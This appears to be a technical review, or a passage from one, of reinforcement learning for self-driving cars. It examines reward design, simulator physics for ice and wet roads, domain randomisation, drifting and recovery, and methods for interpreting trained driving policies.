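Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on RL for driving, all from 2020 or earlier, and examined ten in detail. They developed eight sanity checks to catch common errors in reward design and applied them to the published rewards. A reward that fails any of the first four checks is faulty, while failing any of the last four is a warning. The bad-road examples in the table are illustrations and do not come from the paper.

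| Check | Sign of trouble | Example on a bad road |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Points for a style of driving instead of its outcome | Points for staying centred discourage steering round ice |
| Preference order | A clearly worse drive scores higher | Crashing on the way scores above staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | Driving pays despite too many crashes | Setting off in a blizzard pays at one crash per 10 km |
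| Loopholes | Unwanted behaviour earns points | The car circles on a dry stretch to collect progress points |
| Missing attributes | An outcome that matters has no term | Water entering the cabin costs nothing |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms count the same outcome | A repair bill counts again as crash damage |
| Trial-and-error tuning | Designers adjust weights until the driving looks right | All the tuning takes place on dry roads |
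| Incomplete description | Key settings are missing | Nobody can tell whether a crash ends the drive |

Nine of the ten rewards gave enough information to compare a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that never leaves its parking space. Seven of those nine scored the crash higher.

To measure risk tolerance, Knox and colleagues looked for the success rate q at which a reward is indifferent between staying parked and setting off:

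G(parked) = q · G(success) + (1 − q) · G(crash)

If success scores 10, parking −5 and a crash −10, a policy that maximises expected reward will drive on rather than park whenever its probability of success is above q = 0.25. At that threshold, it crashes three times for every successful trip on average. On a 1 km route with crashes at the halfway point, that is one collision every 0.83 km.

None of the nine rewards required safer driving than a rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. Under even the strictest, LeTS-Drive's, a policy could crash about 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager and still be acceptable. One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply, and the calculations ignore discounting, but the gap is far too large for these details to explain. This matters particularly in storms, because human drivers sometimes decide not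 to set off, and a reward that tolerates so many crashes gives a policy little incentive to learn to do the same.

One argument for light crash penalties is that a policy crashes often early in training, so a heavy penalty may teach it not to move at all. *DriveMind* (2025) describes two comparison systems whose only reward was −1 for a crash. One of them settled at nearly zero speed, which the paper attributes to the lack of any reward for driving. Another system was rewarded for progress, but its large safety penalties often made it too cautious. Knox and colleagues argue that designers can instead start with a light penalty and raise it to its true weight as the policy improves. They also suggest scoring outcomes in money, using figures such as the $11.6 million that the US Department of Transportation assigned to a statistical life in 2020. Designers would then at least have to state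 how much worse a crash at 15 m/s is than one at 7 m/s.

Jaeger and colleagues found a loophole in a popular reward called Roach, which gives a car points for standing still at a red light. Some policies learned to wait at green lights for the next red one. Most later stopped doing this, but they still slowed down as they approached green lights, presumably because this made them more likely to meet a red, though a passenger would probably have taken it for caution.

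### Self-play

In self-play, the same policy drives all the cars in a simulation and learns from how they interact. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple, 2025) describes GIGAFLOW, the largest published example. Its policy used no human driving data and drove 1.6 billion km in simulation, about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors.

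The reward combines points for reaching waypoints with penalties for crashes, leaving the road, discomfort and running red lights. Crashes at high speed carry an extra penalty. Training discards the recorded moments in which the chosen action made little difference, which are about 80% of the total.

The policy learned to merge in turn, overtake stopped vehicles and change lanes to avoid a car cutting in, although nobody programmed any manoeuvre. When the researchers blocked the road 156 m ahead, it took another route. In one test it briefly entered the oncoming lane to escape an accelerating tailgater. With settings that put safety first, the simulated cars averaged over 3 million km between incidents. The paper gives about 829,000 km per police-reported crash for US drivers, but this figure is not comparable with the simulated one because it comes from real roads and weather.

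GIGAFLOW also gives each car its own reward weights and feeds them to the policy as inputs. An operator can then change the driving style without retraining, for instance by lowering the red-light weight so the car runs more red lights. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) similarly describes simulated drivers that researchers can tune to a chosen collision rate. In principle, an operator could raise the crash weight whenever it snows.

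Sisask and colleagues tested how well adjusting a car's penalties controls its driving, using smaller policies trained in a similar way on a map of Tartu, Estonia. Cars with a very low penalty for leaving the road left it more often, but raising the penalty above a quarter of its maximum made no further difference. About half of all collisions involved a car whose crash penalty was in the lowest tenth of the range, although only about 19% of randomly chosen pairs of cars would include one.

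The same policies exploited a gap in the red-light penalty. The simulator drew each red line only across the lane entering the junction, so some cars drove round it through the oncoming lane. About 16% of the 110 red-light violations that the researchers inspected happened this way. The reward also had no term for giving way at stop lines, and a policy trained only on rewards lacks the habit that might make a human driver give way even when it hardly matters. When two cars met at a junction, the one on the main road gave way in 59% of cases, and hiding the stop lines changed the outcome in only one of 63 scenes.

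Discounting can also make running a red light score higher than waiting, if the wait is long enough. GIGAFLOW therefore capped red lights at 10 s in training. The trained policy coped with longer red lights in tests, but the tests did not include a wait with no visible end, such as at a flooded street.

We can learn little about driving on snow from either project. GIGAFLOW's cars can always brake at up to 5 m/s², which stops a car from 15 m/s in about 23 m, so a stationary obstacle 30 m ahead never forces a choice between braking and swerving. Because that choice never comes up in training, even a sensible crash penalty doesn't affect how the policy makes it.

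Policies trained only to maximise reward may also be hard for people to predict, as *SPACeR* (2025) warns. It therefore adds a reward for driving that is likely under a model of human drivers. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) instead adds a small amount of recorded human driving to the training. With 100 training maps, 30 minutes of recordings cut the at-fault collision rate in one test from 28.9% to 16.8%, while three hours cut it only to 21.8%. The rate was far lower, at 3.8%, with 50,000 maps and no human data.

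### Fine-tuning an imitation-trained policy

In most recent work on end-to-end driving, RL starts with a policy that has already learned from human driving. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes RL as a way to refine a policy that already drives competently. How the final policy drives therefore depends on that earlier learning as well as on the reward.

A common method maximises the expected return minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the action probabilities have moved from those of the original policy π₀. For a single decision, the best new policy has a simple form:

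π(a) ∝ π₀(a) · exp(Q(a)/β)

Suppose drivers nearly always brake in an emergency, so the original policy swerves only 1% of the time. Under the flat penalty at p = 0.4, swerving scores 6 points more than braking. Fine-tuning then raises the probability of swerving to 7% with β = 3, and to 80% with β = 1. Engineers may have chosen β only to keep training stable, but it can determine whether the car brakes like a human or swerves as the reward favours.

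*MindDrive* (2025) used a KL penalty while fine-tuning a vision-language driving model in simulation. The model picks high-level actions such as stopping, and RL penalised it for collisions, running red lights, leaving the route and ignoring stop signs. Fine-tuning raised the success rate by 5.79 percentage points. The stop-sign penalty helped a lot, probably because it is closely tied to one action. But another penalty gave conflicting signals, and overtaking became noticeably worse. A penalty aimed at one fault can therefore weaken a manoeuvre the car may need elsewhere, such as passing a stranded vehicle on a snowy road.

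Developers can also replace the hand-written formula with comparisons. A person or an automatic judge picks the better of two drives, and training makes the chosen one more likely. *DriveDPO* (2025) uses this approach to favour safer paths. It criticises TrajHF, a system from about the same time, for learning the driving style people prefer without explicitly considering safety.

Comparisons have their own weakness in the brake-or-swerve example, because they can ignore how bad a crash is. Suppose judges see one recorded outcome for each manoeuvre, and training counts only which manoeuvre won. At p = 0.4, 60% of swerves end cleanly and look better than braking into the obstacle, while the other 40% end in a crash at 15 m/s and look worse. Swerving then wins 60% of the comparisons, however bad the crashes in the other 40% are. Asking the judges how much worse each crash was would help, as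 would showing them the whole range of outcomes.

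## How does the simulator's road physics shape the policy?

A reward function scores what happens in the simulator, so a policy can learn to allow for ice only if the simulated car slides on it. In the brake-or-swerve example, the better manoeuvre depended on p, the chance that the swerve fails. Many simulators used for large-scale training do not model tyre slip, so a swerve in them never ends in a skid, whatever the surface.

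### Why fast simulators leave out tyre slip

The usual shortcut is the kinematic bicycle model. It treats the two front wheels as one and the two rear wheels as one, and assumes that each wheel rolls exactly where it points. A car with wheelbase L and front wheels turned by an angle δ then follows a circle of radius

R = L / tan δ

Neither speed nor grip appears in this formula. With a wheelbase of 2.6 m and the wheels turned by 30°, the radius is 4.5 m. At 15 m/s that turn needs a sideways acceleration of v²/R = 50 m/s², but dry asphalt with a friction coefficient (μ) of 0.8 allows only 7.8 m/s². At this speed a real car reaches the limit of its grip with the wheels turned by about 5° on dry asphalt, 2° on snow and less than 1° on ice. Unless the simulator adds a separate limit, a policy can earn points with turns that need more grip than any road tyre can provide.

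A real tyre produces sideways force only when it points slightly away from its direction of travel. As *Race to Recovery* (Ilie, Cabral and Givigi, 2026) describes, the force rises steadily while this slip angle is small, peaks near the friction limit and then falls as the tyre starts to slide. Past the peak, turning the wheel further produces less force. A policy that has only driven a kinematic car has learned that more steering always means more turning, which isn't true in a slide. It may also have learned to brake and steer hard at the same time, because its simulator had no friction circle.

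Researchers accept these faults because the shortcut is so fast. In *SceneFactory*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared simulators on the same graphics card. Waymax, which uses kinematic cars, computed about 64 million vehicle steps per second, while their own simulator, which calculates forces on the body and wheels, computed 19,250. The comparison favours Waymax, because its cars followed a script while SceneFactory was also training a policy, but this can't explain a 3,300-fold gap. Gu and colleagues ran BeamNG.tech, a detailed driving simulator, at only about two steps per second. At that rate, the 150 million steps they needed would have taken more than two years.

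### From simple physics to fuller physics, and back

SceneFactory runs up to 256 small worlds at once, each with a road layout from Waymo's recordings and up to 16 cars. Each car weighs 1,800 kg and has suspension, steering joints and four wheels in contact with the ground. Zhu and colleagues trained one policy on these rigid-body cars and another on a kinematic model, with the same roads, observations and rewards. They tested both policies under both kinds of physics, using 624 cars across 64 unfamiliar layouts, all on dry asphalt.

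| Trained on | Tested on | Reached destination | Hit another vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kinematic | Kinematic | 100% | 3.4% |
| Kinematic | Rigid-body | 47.3% | 14.7% |
| Rigid-body | Rigid-body | 80.1% | 4.6% |
| Rigid-body | Kinematic | 99.5% | 48.2% |

The kinematic policy had a perfect score when the simulator didn't model the car's weight, suspension or wheel slip. When these were added, still without rain or ice, the policy reached fewer than half of its destinations.

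Nearly half the cars in the last row hit something, ten times the rate under the physics used in training. Zhu and colleagues present this row as a successful transfer, but collisions did not end a drive in these tests, so a car could hit another vehicle and still arrive. They attribute the collisions to the policy steering extra hard to overcome forces that no longer existed. Training on more detailed physics therefore fits a policy to one particular car and doesn't make it safe under simpler physics.

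The experiment replaced the whole vehicle model, so it can't show how much of the damage came from missing tyre slip and how much from other differences, such as suspension. It also compared only one trained policy of each kind. The rigid-body car is also an approximation. Its designers tuned it to imitate another simulated car, not a real one, and replaced the slip-angle forces with damping that resists sideways motion and rotation. The damping settings stay the same when the road gets wet, so part of the car's stability does not decrease as grip falls.

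### A policy that knows the road is wet

SceneFactory can also calculate a friction coefficient from the road surface and water depth. Zhu and colleagues used this to compare a policy trained only on dry roads with a friction-aware policy, which had wet roads in a tenth of its training worlds. The friction-aware policy received four numbers describing the surface and water depth, so it never had to infer that a road was wet.

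The last column of the table uses a measure called the deceleration rate to avoid a crash (DRAC). For a car closing on another at speed v across a gap d, it is

DRAC = v²/(2d)

The table gives the average, over all cars, of the highest value each one reached.

| Road | Policy | Reached destination | Hit another vehicle | Mean peak DRAC (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | Friction-aware | 77.2% | 5.1% | 37.1 |
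| Dry | Dry-only | 77.9% | 6.3% | 50.2 |
| Moderately wet (0.5 mm of water) | Friction-aware | 77.9% | 5.9% | 27.8 |
| Moderately wet (0.5 mm of water) | Dry-only | 78.0% | 6.3% | 58.7 |
| Hard rain (2 mm of water) | Friction-aware | 8.2% | 0.6% | 0.93 |
| Hard rain (2 mm of water) | Dry-only | 8.0% | 1.0% | 0.99 |

On the moderately wet road, both policies reached their destinations equally often, and their collision counts differed by only two or three cars out of 624. Zhu and colleagues call this a negative result and attribute it to too little training on wet roads and too coarse a measure of success.

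DRAC measures how close the conflicts were, not how hard the car braked, so the friction-aware policy's lower score, 27.8 against 58.7 m/s², does not support their further suggestion that it braked more gently. Both scores are far above the 8.4 m/s² or so that was the hardest any car could brake on that road. Two cars closing at 5 m/s score about 59 when they are 21 cm apart and about 28 when they are 45 cm apart. The friction-aware policy may have kept larger gaps, driven more slowly near other cars or taken different paths. Because DRAC divides by the gap, a few cars that touched or nearly touched could also account for much of the average. Part of the difference was already there on the dry road, where the scores were 37.1 and 50.2.

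The moderately wet road has a friction coefficient (μ) of 0.86, about the same as an ordinary dry road. With 2 mm of water, μ drops to 0.001, and the collision rate is low mainly because the cars can barely move. In SceneFactory's formula, nearly all of the loss of friction occurs between 0.5 mm and 1 mm of water, a range the tests did not cover.

Two shortcuts limit what any policy could learn about water in SceneFactory. Each world has a single value of μ, so no car ever meets a wet patch. SceneFactory also calculates that value only once, for a car travelling at 50 km/h, so slowing down shortens the stopping distance but never restores grip. On a real road, tyres that have started to float on standing water regain contact as the car slows, which is a large part of why drivers slow down. Zhu and colleagues have not checked the friction values against measurements from real roads. Their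 paper is also inconsistent about whether grip differed between the training worlds or only the four numbers did.

### Learning the physics of ice from eight hours of driving

Gu and colleagues designed a method, Sim2Sim2Sim, to keep BeamNG's detailed physics without being limited to its two steps per second. A person drove a car in BeamNG for eight hours, four on asphalt and four on a mixture of asphalt and ice, with turns, U-turns and sudden braking. The researchers then trained neural networks to predict the car's next movement from the last 1.2 seconds of motion and commands. They used these networks in place of the physics in a fast simulator, where they trained driving policies for seven hours at about 6,000 steps per second. They then tested the policies in BeamNG.

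The study compared two main kinds of learned physics. One was a transformer, a general-purpose neural network with no built-in knowledge of cars. The other estimated the coefficients of a standard tyre formula, kept them within plausible limits and, for driving on ice, added a learned correction. For each kind, the study trained one policy on asphalt only and another on a surface that switched at random between asphalt and ice.

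The first test used turns from Waymo's recordings in the fast simulator, and the road turned to ice three seconds into each turn. In the second, each policy made ten runs on a 2.8 km BeamNG racetrack with seven patches of ice.

| Learned physics | Training surface | Success when a turn became icy | Share of the track covered before losing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Asphalt | 27.5% | 19.0% |
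| Transformer | Asphalt and ice | 39.0% | 58.7% |
| Tyre formula + correction | Asphalt | 18.0% | 40.4% |
| Tyre formula + correction | Asphalt and ice | 19.5% | 83.4% |

Practice on ice helped in every comparison, but by very different amounts. For the tyre-formula policy, it made almost no difference in the icy turns but doubled the distance on the track. A developer who tested only the turns would have chosen the transformer, but the other policy went considerably further on the track.

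Even the best policy failed in 61% of the turns and, on average, did not complete a lap. These policies are controllers, rewarded for keeping to a planned path and speed, and on the track the plan was the fastest recorded lap of a racing car. This plan partly explains the failures, because a planner that accounted for the ice would have set a slower lap. The results therefore measure how well a controller handles an unsuitable plan, rather than the performance of a complete driving system on ice.

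### Accurate predictions, jerky driving

On dry asphalt, the transformer predicted the car's position most accurately. After one second it was off by 21 cm on average, compared with 33 cm for the tyre formula and 54 cm for a kinematic model with learned pedal and steering responses. But the policy trained on the transformer had the jerkiest steering on the dry racetrack in BeamNG. Its steering commands changed from step to step nearly five times as much as those of the policy trained on the tyre formula, and almost twice as much as those of the policy trained on the kinematic model.

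Gu and colleagues offer a possible explanation. The accuracy test used manoeuvres the human driver had performed, whereas reinforcement learning tries many others. When the model wrongly predicts that an odd burst of steering will help, the policy receives a reward for it and learns to repeat it. A flexible network may contain more of these errors than a formula constrained to behave like a tyre. The policy exploits them as it would exploit loopholes in a badly designed reward, but here the mistake is in the simulated physics.

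Neither accuracy nor a sensible structure is therefore enough to justify choosing a training simulator. A policy trained on the tyre formula with asphalt data alone was the smoothest on the dry track, but covered only 29.6% of the icy one.

### Lane keeping in snow

Instead of modelling ice more closely, a designer can make the car's controls unreliable during training and hope that the policy learns to leave a margin. Aghdasian, Abdollahi and Iglie (2025), in *Tackling Snow-Induced Challenges*, did this for lane keeping in the CARLA simulator. They trained a second network, the adversary, to make the car drive as badly as possible. The car carried out a blend of the two networks' commands:

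command = (1 − α) × policy's command + α × adversary's command

with α = 0.1. If the policy steers left at 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1 and the adversary steers fully right, the car steers left at only 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.08. Aghdasian and colleagues also added artificial snowflakes to the camera images and removed lane markings at random. They trained the policies at μ = 0.6 and tested them at 0.5 on 50 random routes.

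| Controller | Typical distance from lane centre |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.42 m |
| With adversary | 0.34 m |
| With adversary and memory of recent observations | 0.27 m |
| With adversary, trained directly on camera images | 0.23 m |

The adversary alone reduced the error by about a fifth. The two better controllers involved other changes too, so their gains are weaker evidence about slippery roads in particular. A friction coefficient of 0.5 is also high for snow. At 15 m/s, it makes the braking distance only about 4 m longer than at the training value, whereas a μ of 0.3 would make it 19 m longer. The study reports lane position but no stopping distances, and it has no results for the same controllers on a dry road, which would have shown how much the snow worsened their performance.

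The adversary also differs from real ice. With α at 0.1, nine-tenths of the policy's command always gets through, and steering harder always overcomes some of the interference. But once a tyre is sliding, steering harder can make things worse.

Finally, Aghdasian and colleagues fine-tuned their controllers on a small amount of real driving and tested them on a small robot car. The track was made of tatami mats, with fake snow and patches of oil. They report that the camera-based controller followed the path more steadily and recovered better from disturbances, but they give no error figures for these runs.

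### One policy for many levels of grip

Domain randomisation of road physics varies the surface the policy practises on from one drive to the next. *Learning to Drift with Individual Wheel Drive* (2025), for example, draws new random values for three coefficients of its tyre formula at the start of each drive and adds random disturbances to the tyre forces during the drive. Gu and colleagues use a version with only two surfaces, switching randomly between asphalt and ice.

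A policy that can't tell the surfaces apart has to choose one behaviour for all of them. Take the bend of 50 m radius again, with its limits of 20 m/s on dry asphalt, 12 m/s on snow and 7 m/s on ice. Suppose that 90% of training drives are dry, 9% are snowy and 1% are icy. A car that gets round scores its speed in m/s, and one that slides off loses C points. The average scores are then:

| Penalty C | At 20 m/s | At 12 m/s | At 7 m/s | Best speed |
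|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15.0 | 11.6 | 7.0 | 20 m/s |
| 100 | 8.0 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 12 m/s |
| 1,000 | −82.0 | 1.9 | 7.0 | 7 m/s |

With the heaviest penalty, the policy is safe everywhere but takes dry bends at about a third of the speed they allow. Engineers often criticise domain randomisation for this kind of cautious compromise. With the lightest penalty, the compromise favours speed instead, and the policy slides off every snowy and icy bend however long it trains, because those bends are too rare to outweigh the points for speed. A developer's statement that a policy has trained on ice is therefore of little use without the proportion of ice and the penalty.

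Ilie and colleagues cite earlier findings that too much randomisation harms performance, and keep theirs small. They vary the four most important tyre coefficients and the least certain steering and motor properties, typically by 5% and never by more than 15%. That range suits one car with worn tyres, but it is far smaller than the eightfold difference between dry asphalt and ice.

A policy given the surface type could take the bend at 20, 12 or 7 m/s, depending on the surface, and average 19.2 points without ever sliding off. A policy without that input could get part of this benefit by inferring grip from how the car has just responded. If it commands 4 m/s² of braking for half a second, the car loses 2 m/s on dry asphalt, about 1.5 m/s on snow and 0.5 m/s on ice. A network that receives its recent commands and the resulting motion can learn to distinguish these surfaces. In principle,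 it can also learn to tap the brakes before a bend to test the grip, if the information earns more points than the tap loses.

Stanford University's *Stanford autonomous car learns to handle unknown conditions* describes an early test of this idea on a real car. The researchers trained a neural network on 200,000 simulated trajectories and on real driving, some of it on an icy track near the Arctic Circle. The network was given the car's recent manoeuvres but no value for friction. On a racetrack, it controlled the car about as well as a conventional controller that was given the conditions in advance. In simulation, it outperformed the conventional controller on high and low friction, and especially on a mixture of the two. The researchers stressed that the network did not perform well in conditions it had not experienced.

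Other systems estimate μ explicitly or receive it as an input. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), the planner for a drifting car learns a local friction coefficient as the car drives and uses it to correct its calculations. *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (2026) includes μ in the policy's inputs so that one policy can cover many surfaces, but a car on a real road would need some way to obtain μ.

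Gu and colleagues found that giving a policy the correct surface label can make it drive worse. When they gave the tyre-formula policy the true label, asphalt or ice, it covered 28.8% of the icy track, compared with 83.4% without the label. For the transformer the figures were 53.5% and 58.7%, a difference well within the variation between runs. Their explanation is that a policy with the label learns how the imperfect training model behaves on "ice", and BeamNG's ice behaves differently. Without the label, the policy has to respond to sideways velocity and rotation, which mean the same thing in both simulators.

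Those policies had no memory of recent motion either, and Gu and colleagues suggest that memory may be unnecessary if training is varied enough. The policies could use sideways velocity and yaw rate to react to a slide, but not to slow down before it. When the researchers replaced these measurements with a single speed reading in a separate test on dry asphalt, the transformer-trained policy's distance from the planned path rose from 9 cm to 50 cm.

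Memory also has a limit, because recent motion describes the road the car has already crossed. If a car has braked firmly on dry asphalt for ten minutes, it has good evidence about the grip there, but that evidence is misleading on a frozen bridge. A simulator can make this problem worse by keeping μ constant during each drive, as SceneFactory and *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* do. In training, a policy with memory can then safely measure the grip once and rely on that measurement until the end of the drive, so it would learn to trust the measurement more than it should on a road with patches of ice.

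### When sliding becomes the best solution

Most driving policies should avoid slides, but some learn to slide on purpose. Ilie and colleagues trained a simulated one-tenth-scale car to race. The reward had a term for progress along the track and a penalty for leaving it, but no term for drifting. The policy still learned to drift through corners, because this was the fastest way round on a low-friction surface. *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (2025) had already reported the same behaviour with a similar reward. Its policy drove a real small-scale car faster than an expert who had finished fifth in Poland's indoor championships for radio-controlled cars.

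In a drift the rear tyres slide, and the car points well away from its direction of travel. The driver holds it there by balancing throttle against steering. More throttle uses up grip at the driven rear wheels, which lets the back swing out further. Steering into the slide reduces the sideways force at the front, which slows the rotation. The balance is unstable, so the driver has to keep correcting it. A kinematic simulator models none of this, so a policy trained in one can't learn to drift or to recover from an accidental slide.

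The reward matters as much as the physics. Ilie and colleagues' racing reward did not penalise the car for pointing sideways. Gu and colleagues' penalty for wrong heading would discourage a drift even if it helped the car round the corner. Rewards for ordinary driving usually penalise wrong heading or discomfort, so they would also discourage sliding.

Other projects train policies specifically to drift. Cai, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *High-speed Autonomous Drifting with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded a simulated car for following a drifting path. They report that it coped with unfamiliar tyre friction and vehicle masses. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *At the Limit*, used a digital copy of a small-scale car to train policies to drift in circles and figures of eight. Training worked both from scratch and from expert demonstrations. These results show that policies can learn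 to control a slide when designers make sliding the goal.

Training a policy to race can also teach it to behave like ordinary safety features. *Self driving algorithm for an active four wheel drive racecar* (2025) describes a simulated car whose policy controls the torque at each wheel separately. According to the paper, the policy learned the equivalent of anti-lock brakes and traction control because the car loses time when its wheels spin or lock.

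Ilie and colleagues tested whether a policy that can drift is better at rescuing a car that has lost control. They continued training the racing policy with a new reward that gave 100 points for returning to stable driving in the lane and deducted 50 for leaving the lane and 0.01 for every hundredth of a second. They then started the simulated car in 294 states of spinning and sliding, many of them more violent than any in training. The policy recovered from 109 of them. A standard path-following controller called Stanley recovered from 38, and a controller that repeatedly optimises a short plan recovered from 43. A policy trained only on recovery did worse than the one trained on racing first.

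These scores should be read knowing that Stanley can only steer, not brake or accelerate, and that the researchers deliberately widened the range of starting states until no controller could recover from the most extreme ones. On a real one-tenth-scale car, the policy recovered in half of its attempts from a starting state where Stanley always failed.

On a passenger car, electronic stability control works against this skill by braking individual wheels to stop a slide from developing. That is sensible for most drivers but, as Ilie and colleagues point out, does not help once the car is already out of control. A learned recovery policy would have to take over at that point, and it would need data on how the car was moving. In the study, the controller received the car's sideslip angle and yaw rate as known quantities. The paper does not address how to estimate them on the road.

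## What can be learned from inside the policy, and from the reasons it gives?

Recordings, rewards and simulated physics make some habits more likely than others, but you can't tell from them which habits a particular trained network has. Its developer can inspect every number the network calculates between the camera image and the planned path, but those numbers are hard to interpret. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, for example, has ten billion parameters.

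Suppose a car slows from 15 to 9 m/s before a snowy bend. The policy may have responded to the snow, the bend or the brake lights of the car in front. If it responded only to the bend, it will not slow on a straight snowy road with a junction at the end.

### Saliency and attention maps

A saliency map colours each pixel of an image by how much a small change in it would change the output. If f(x) is the planned speed for an image x, the brightness of pixel i is

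|∂f/∂xᵢ|

Bright snow on the map means that the planned speed is sensitive to the snow. Dark snow doesn't mean that the policy ignores it. Suppose the policy plans

speed = 15 − 6 · min(1, 5s)

where s is the fraction of the road that looks white. When 10% is white, the planned speed is 12 m/s and more snow would lower it, so the snow is bright. When half the road is white, the planned speed is 9 m/s and a little more or less snow makes no difference. The map is then dark over the very snow that took 6 m/s off the speed.

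Attention maps use weights that many networks already compute. A transformer divides the image into patches and, at each layer, mixes information from them using weights that add up to one. These weights show where information came from, but later layers may discard it. Kim and Canny (2017) therefore tested the attended regions in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*. They trained a network to steer from camera images, then hid the regions it attended to and found that some did not affect the output.

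Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the parameters of trained image classifiers with random numbers, which erased what the networks had learned. A saliency map that explains that learning should then change completely. Plain gradient maps did change, but maps from guided backpropagation, a popular method, stayed much the same because they mostly traced edges in the image.

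Lane lines, kerbs and cars all have strong edges, so a map that traces edges looks sensible on almost any road. A sheet of clear ice has few edges and could stay dark on the map whether or not the policy responds to it. Even a map that passes the randomisation test can mislead, as the gradient does in the example with the half-white road.

### Changing one thing in the scene

A counterfactual edit changes one feature of a scene, such as the road surface, and leaves the rest unchanged. The developer runs the policy on both versions and compares the plans.

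Simulators are well suited to testing whether a policy slows on ice because of how the road looks or how the car moves, since they have separate settings for the road's appearance and grip. If the car slows on a road that looks icy but grips like dry asphalt, the policy responds to appearance. If the road looks dry but grips like ice and the car slows only once it slips, the policy responds to the car's motion. An ordinary icy scene changes both appearance and grip, so it can't be used to tell which of the two explanations is right.

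With recorded video, a developer can only edit how the road looks. If making it look wet lowers the planned speed by 2 m/s, some of that drop may be a response to traces of the editing. To check, the developer should also edit the road to look like dry asphalt. If that lowers the speed by 1.5 m/s, only 0.5 m/s of the original drop can be attributed to the wetness.

An edit can also change too little of the model's input. If the car's speed history still shows a driver cruising at 15 m/s and the other cars throw up no spray, most of the evidence still points to a dry road. Cercola and colleagues found that Alpamayo 1.5 depends heavily on its motion history, so adding only a wet sheen might have no effect, even if the model slows in real rain.

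In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) erased objects, such as a stopped truck, that three driving models had named as reasons for their manoeuvres. To make the edits convincing, they compared three editing programs and chose the one that best removed shadows, reflections and glare along with the object. They also discarded scenes where traces remained, such as the red glow from a deleted car's tail lights. A wet-road edit would need the same care, because it would have to add reflections of everything nearby.

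Sometimes a policy is right not to react to an edit. *CausalDriveBench* separates objects that currently affect the car's motion from "dormant" objects, which would affect it after one further change, and from distractors, which are irrelevant to it. Ice in the next lane is dormant for a car that stays in its own lane. Removing the ice should not change that car's path, but it should matter to a car about to move into the icy lane.

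### Is ice represented, and does the plan use it?

Each layer of a network turns the image into a list of numbers called activations, written h. A probe is a small separate classifier that estimates from h whether the road is icy:

P(ice) = σ(w·h + b)

Here σ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1, and the developer fits w and b to labelled images. If the probe works on new images, the layer contains information about ice, or about something that usually accompanies it. Accuracy alone is a poor guide, because if 1% of the images are icy, a probe that always outputs "no ice" is 99% accurate. A probe that responds to white verges can also do well on other images but fail on black ice.

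Even a perfect probe doesn't show that the policy uses the information. Take a tiny network in which h₁ is the sharpness of the bend, h₂ is 1 on ice and 0 elsewhere, and

speed = 15 − 6h₁ + 0 · h₂

We can detect the ice from h₂, but h₂ never affects the speed. This could easily happen in a large driving model. Many such models start from a network trained to describe images, which has to distinguish snow from asphalt. If the later driving data contains little snow, the model may never learn to use that distinction when braking.

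To test for use, the developer changes the activations and lets the rest of the network run:

h′ = h + c·v

where v is the direction in the activations that goes with ice and c sets the size of the change. In the tiny network, changing h₂ from 0 to 1 leaves the speed alone. If the formula were 15 − 6h₂, the same change would lower the speed from 15 to 9 m/s.

This test is harder to interpret in real networks. A large c can produce activations unlike any in training, and the car may slow only because the network is malfunctioning. Adding random vectors of the same length shows whether any disturbance of that size would slow the car. The direction v may also encode both ice and brake lights, and the brake-light part may be what slows the car. Conversely, if the network stores information about ice in two places, removing one copy may change nothing even though the plan depends on ice. Different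 parts of a network can also rely on different information, as in CoinRun, where the critic assigned high value to reaching the wall and the actor just moved right.

Probes need labels, so they find only what someone has thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder, a method developed mainly on language models, looks for features without labels. It rebuilds the activations as a sum

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

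where each d is a fixed direction, each f says how strongly that feature is present, and training penalises using many features at once. A person then looks at the images where a feature is strongest and gives it a name.

An autoencoder with a limited number of features is also less likely to learn one for rare weather. Suppose a feature for ice would cut the rebuilding error by 10 units on the 0.1% of images that show ice, an average of 0.01 units per image. A feature for tree shadows that cuts the error by only 0.1 units on 30% of images saves an average of 0.03 units, so the autoencoder will tend to keep the shadow feature instead. Feature names can also mislead, because a feature named "snow" after the images that activate it most strongly may also respond more weakly to white lorries.

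None of these methods can reveal ice that the sensors did not detect, because if the policy receives identical observations on damp asphalt and black ice, all its activations will be identical too.

### Policies that people can read

Instead of interpreting a network, Paleja, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving*, trained policies simple enough to read. Their Interpretable Continuous Control Trees are decision trees. Each branch tests one measurement, and each leaf, where a path through the tree ends, contains a short formula for the controls. An invented tree for a slippery road might be:

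- if sideways velocity is above 0.5 m/s, steering = −0.3 × yaw rate
- otherwise, steering = −0.1 × distance from the lane centre

Anyone can see from this that the car starts correcting its rotation only once it is already sliding.

Training such a tree is awkward because a yes-or-no test has no useful gradient. Earlier methods therefore trained a "soft" tree, in which each branch weighs all the measurements x and computes a probability of going left:

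y = σ(α(w·x − b))

At every step of training, Paleja and colleagues keep only the most heavily weighted measurement at each branch of the tree and turn the branch's probability into a yes or no. Earlier work made these simplifications only after training. Paleja and colleagues still calculate the gradient as if the smooth version were in place. People can therefore read the same tree that received the reward during training.

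The scores below, for two of the four simulated driving tasks, come from *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Continuous Control*, also by Paleja, Niu and colleagues. Higher scores are better.

| Policy | Lane keeping | Multi-lane ring road |
|---|---|---|
| Largest neural network | 478 | 1,012 |
| Medium neural network | 468 | 1,240 |
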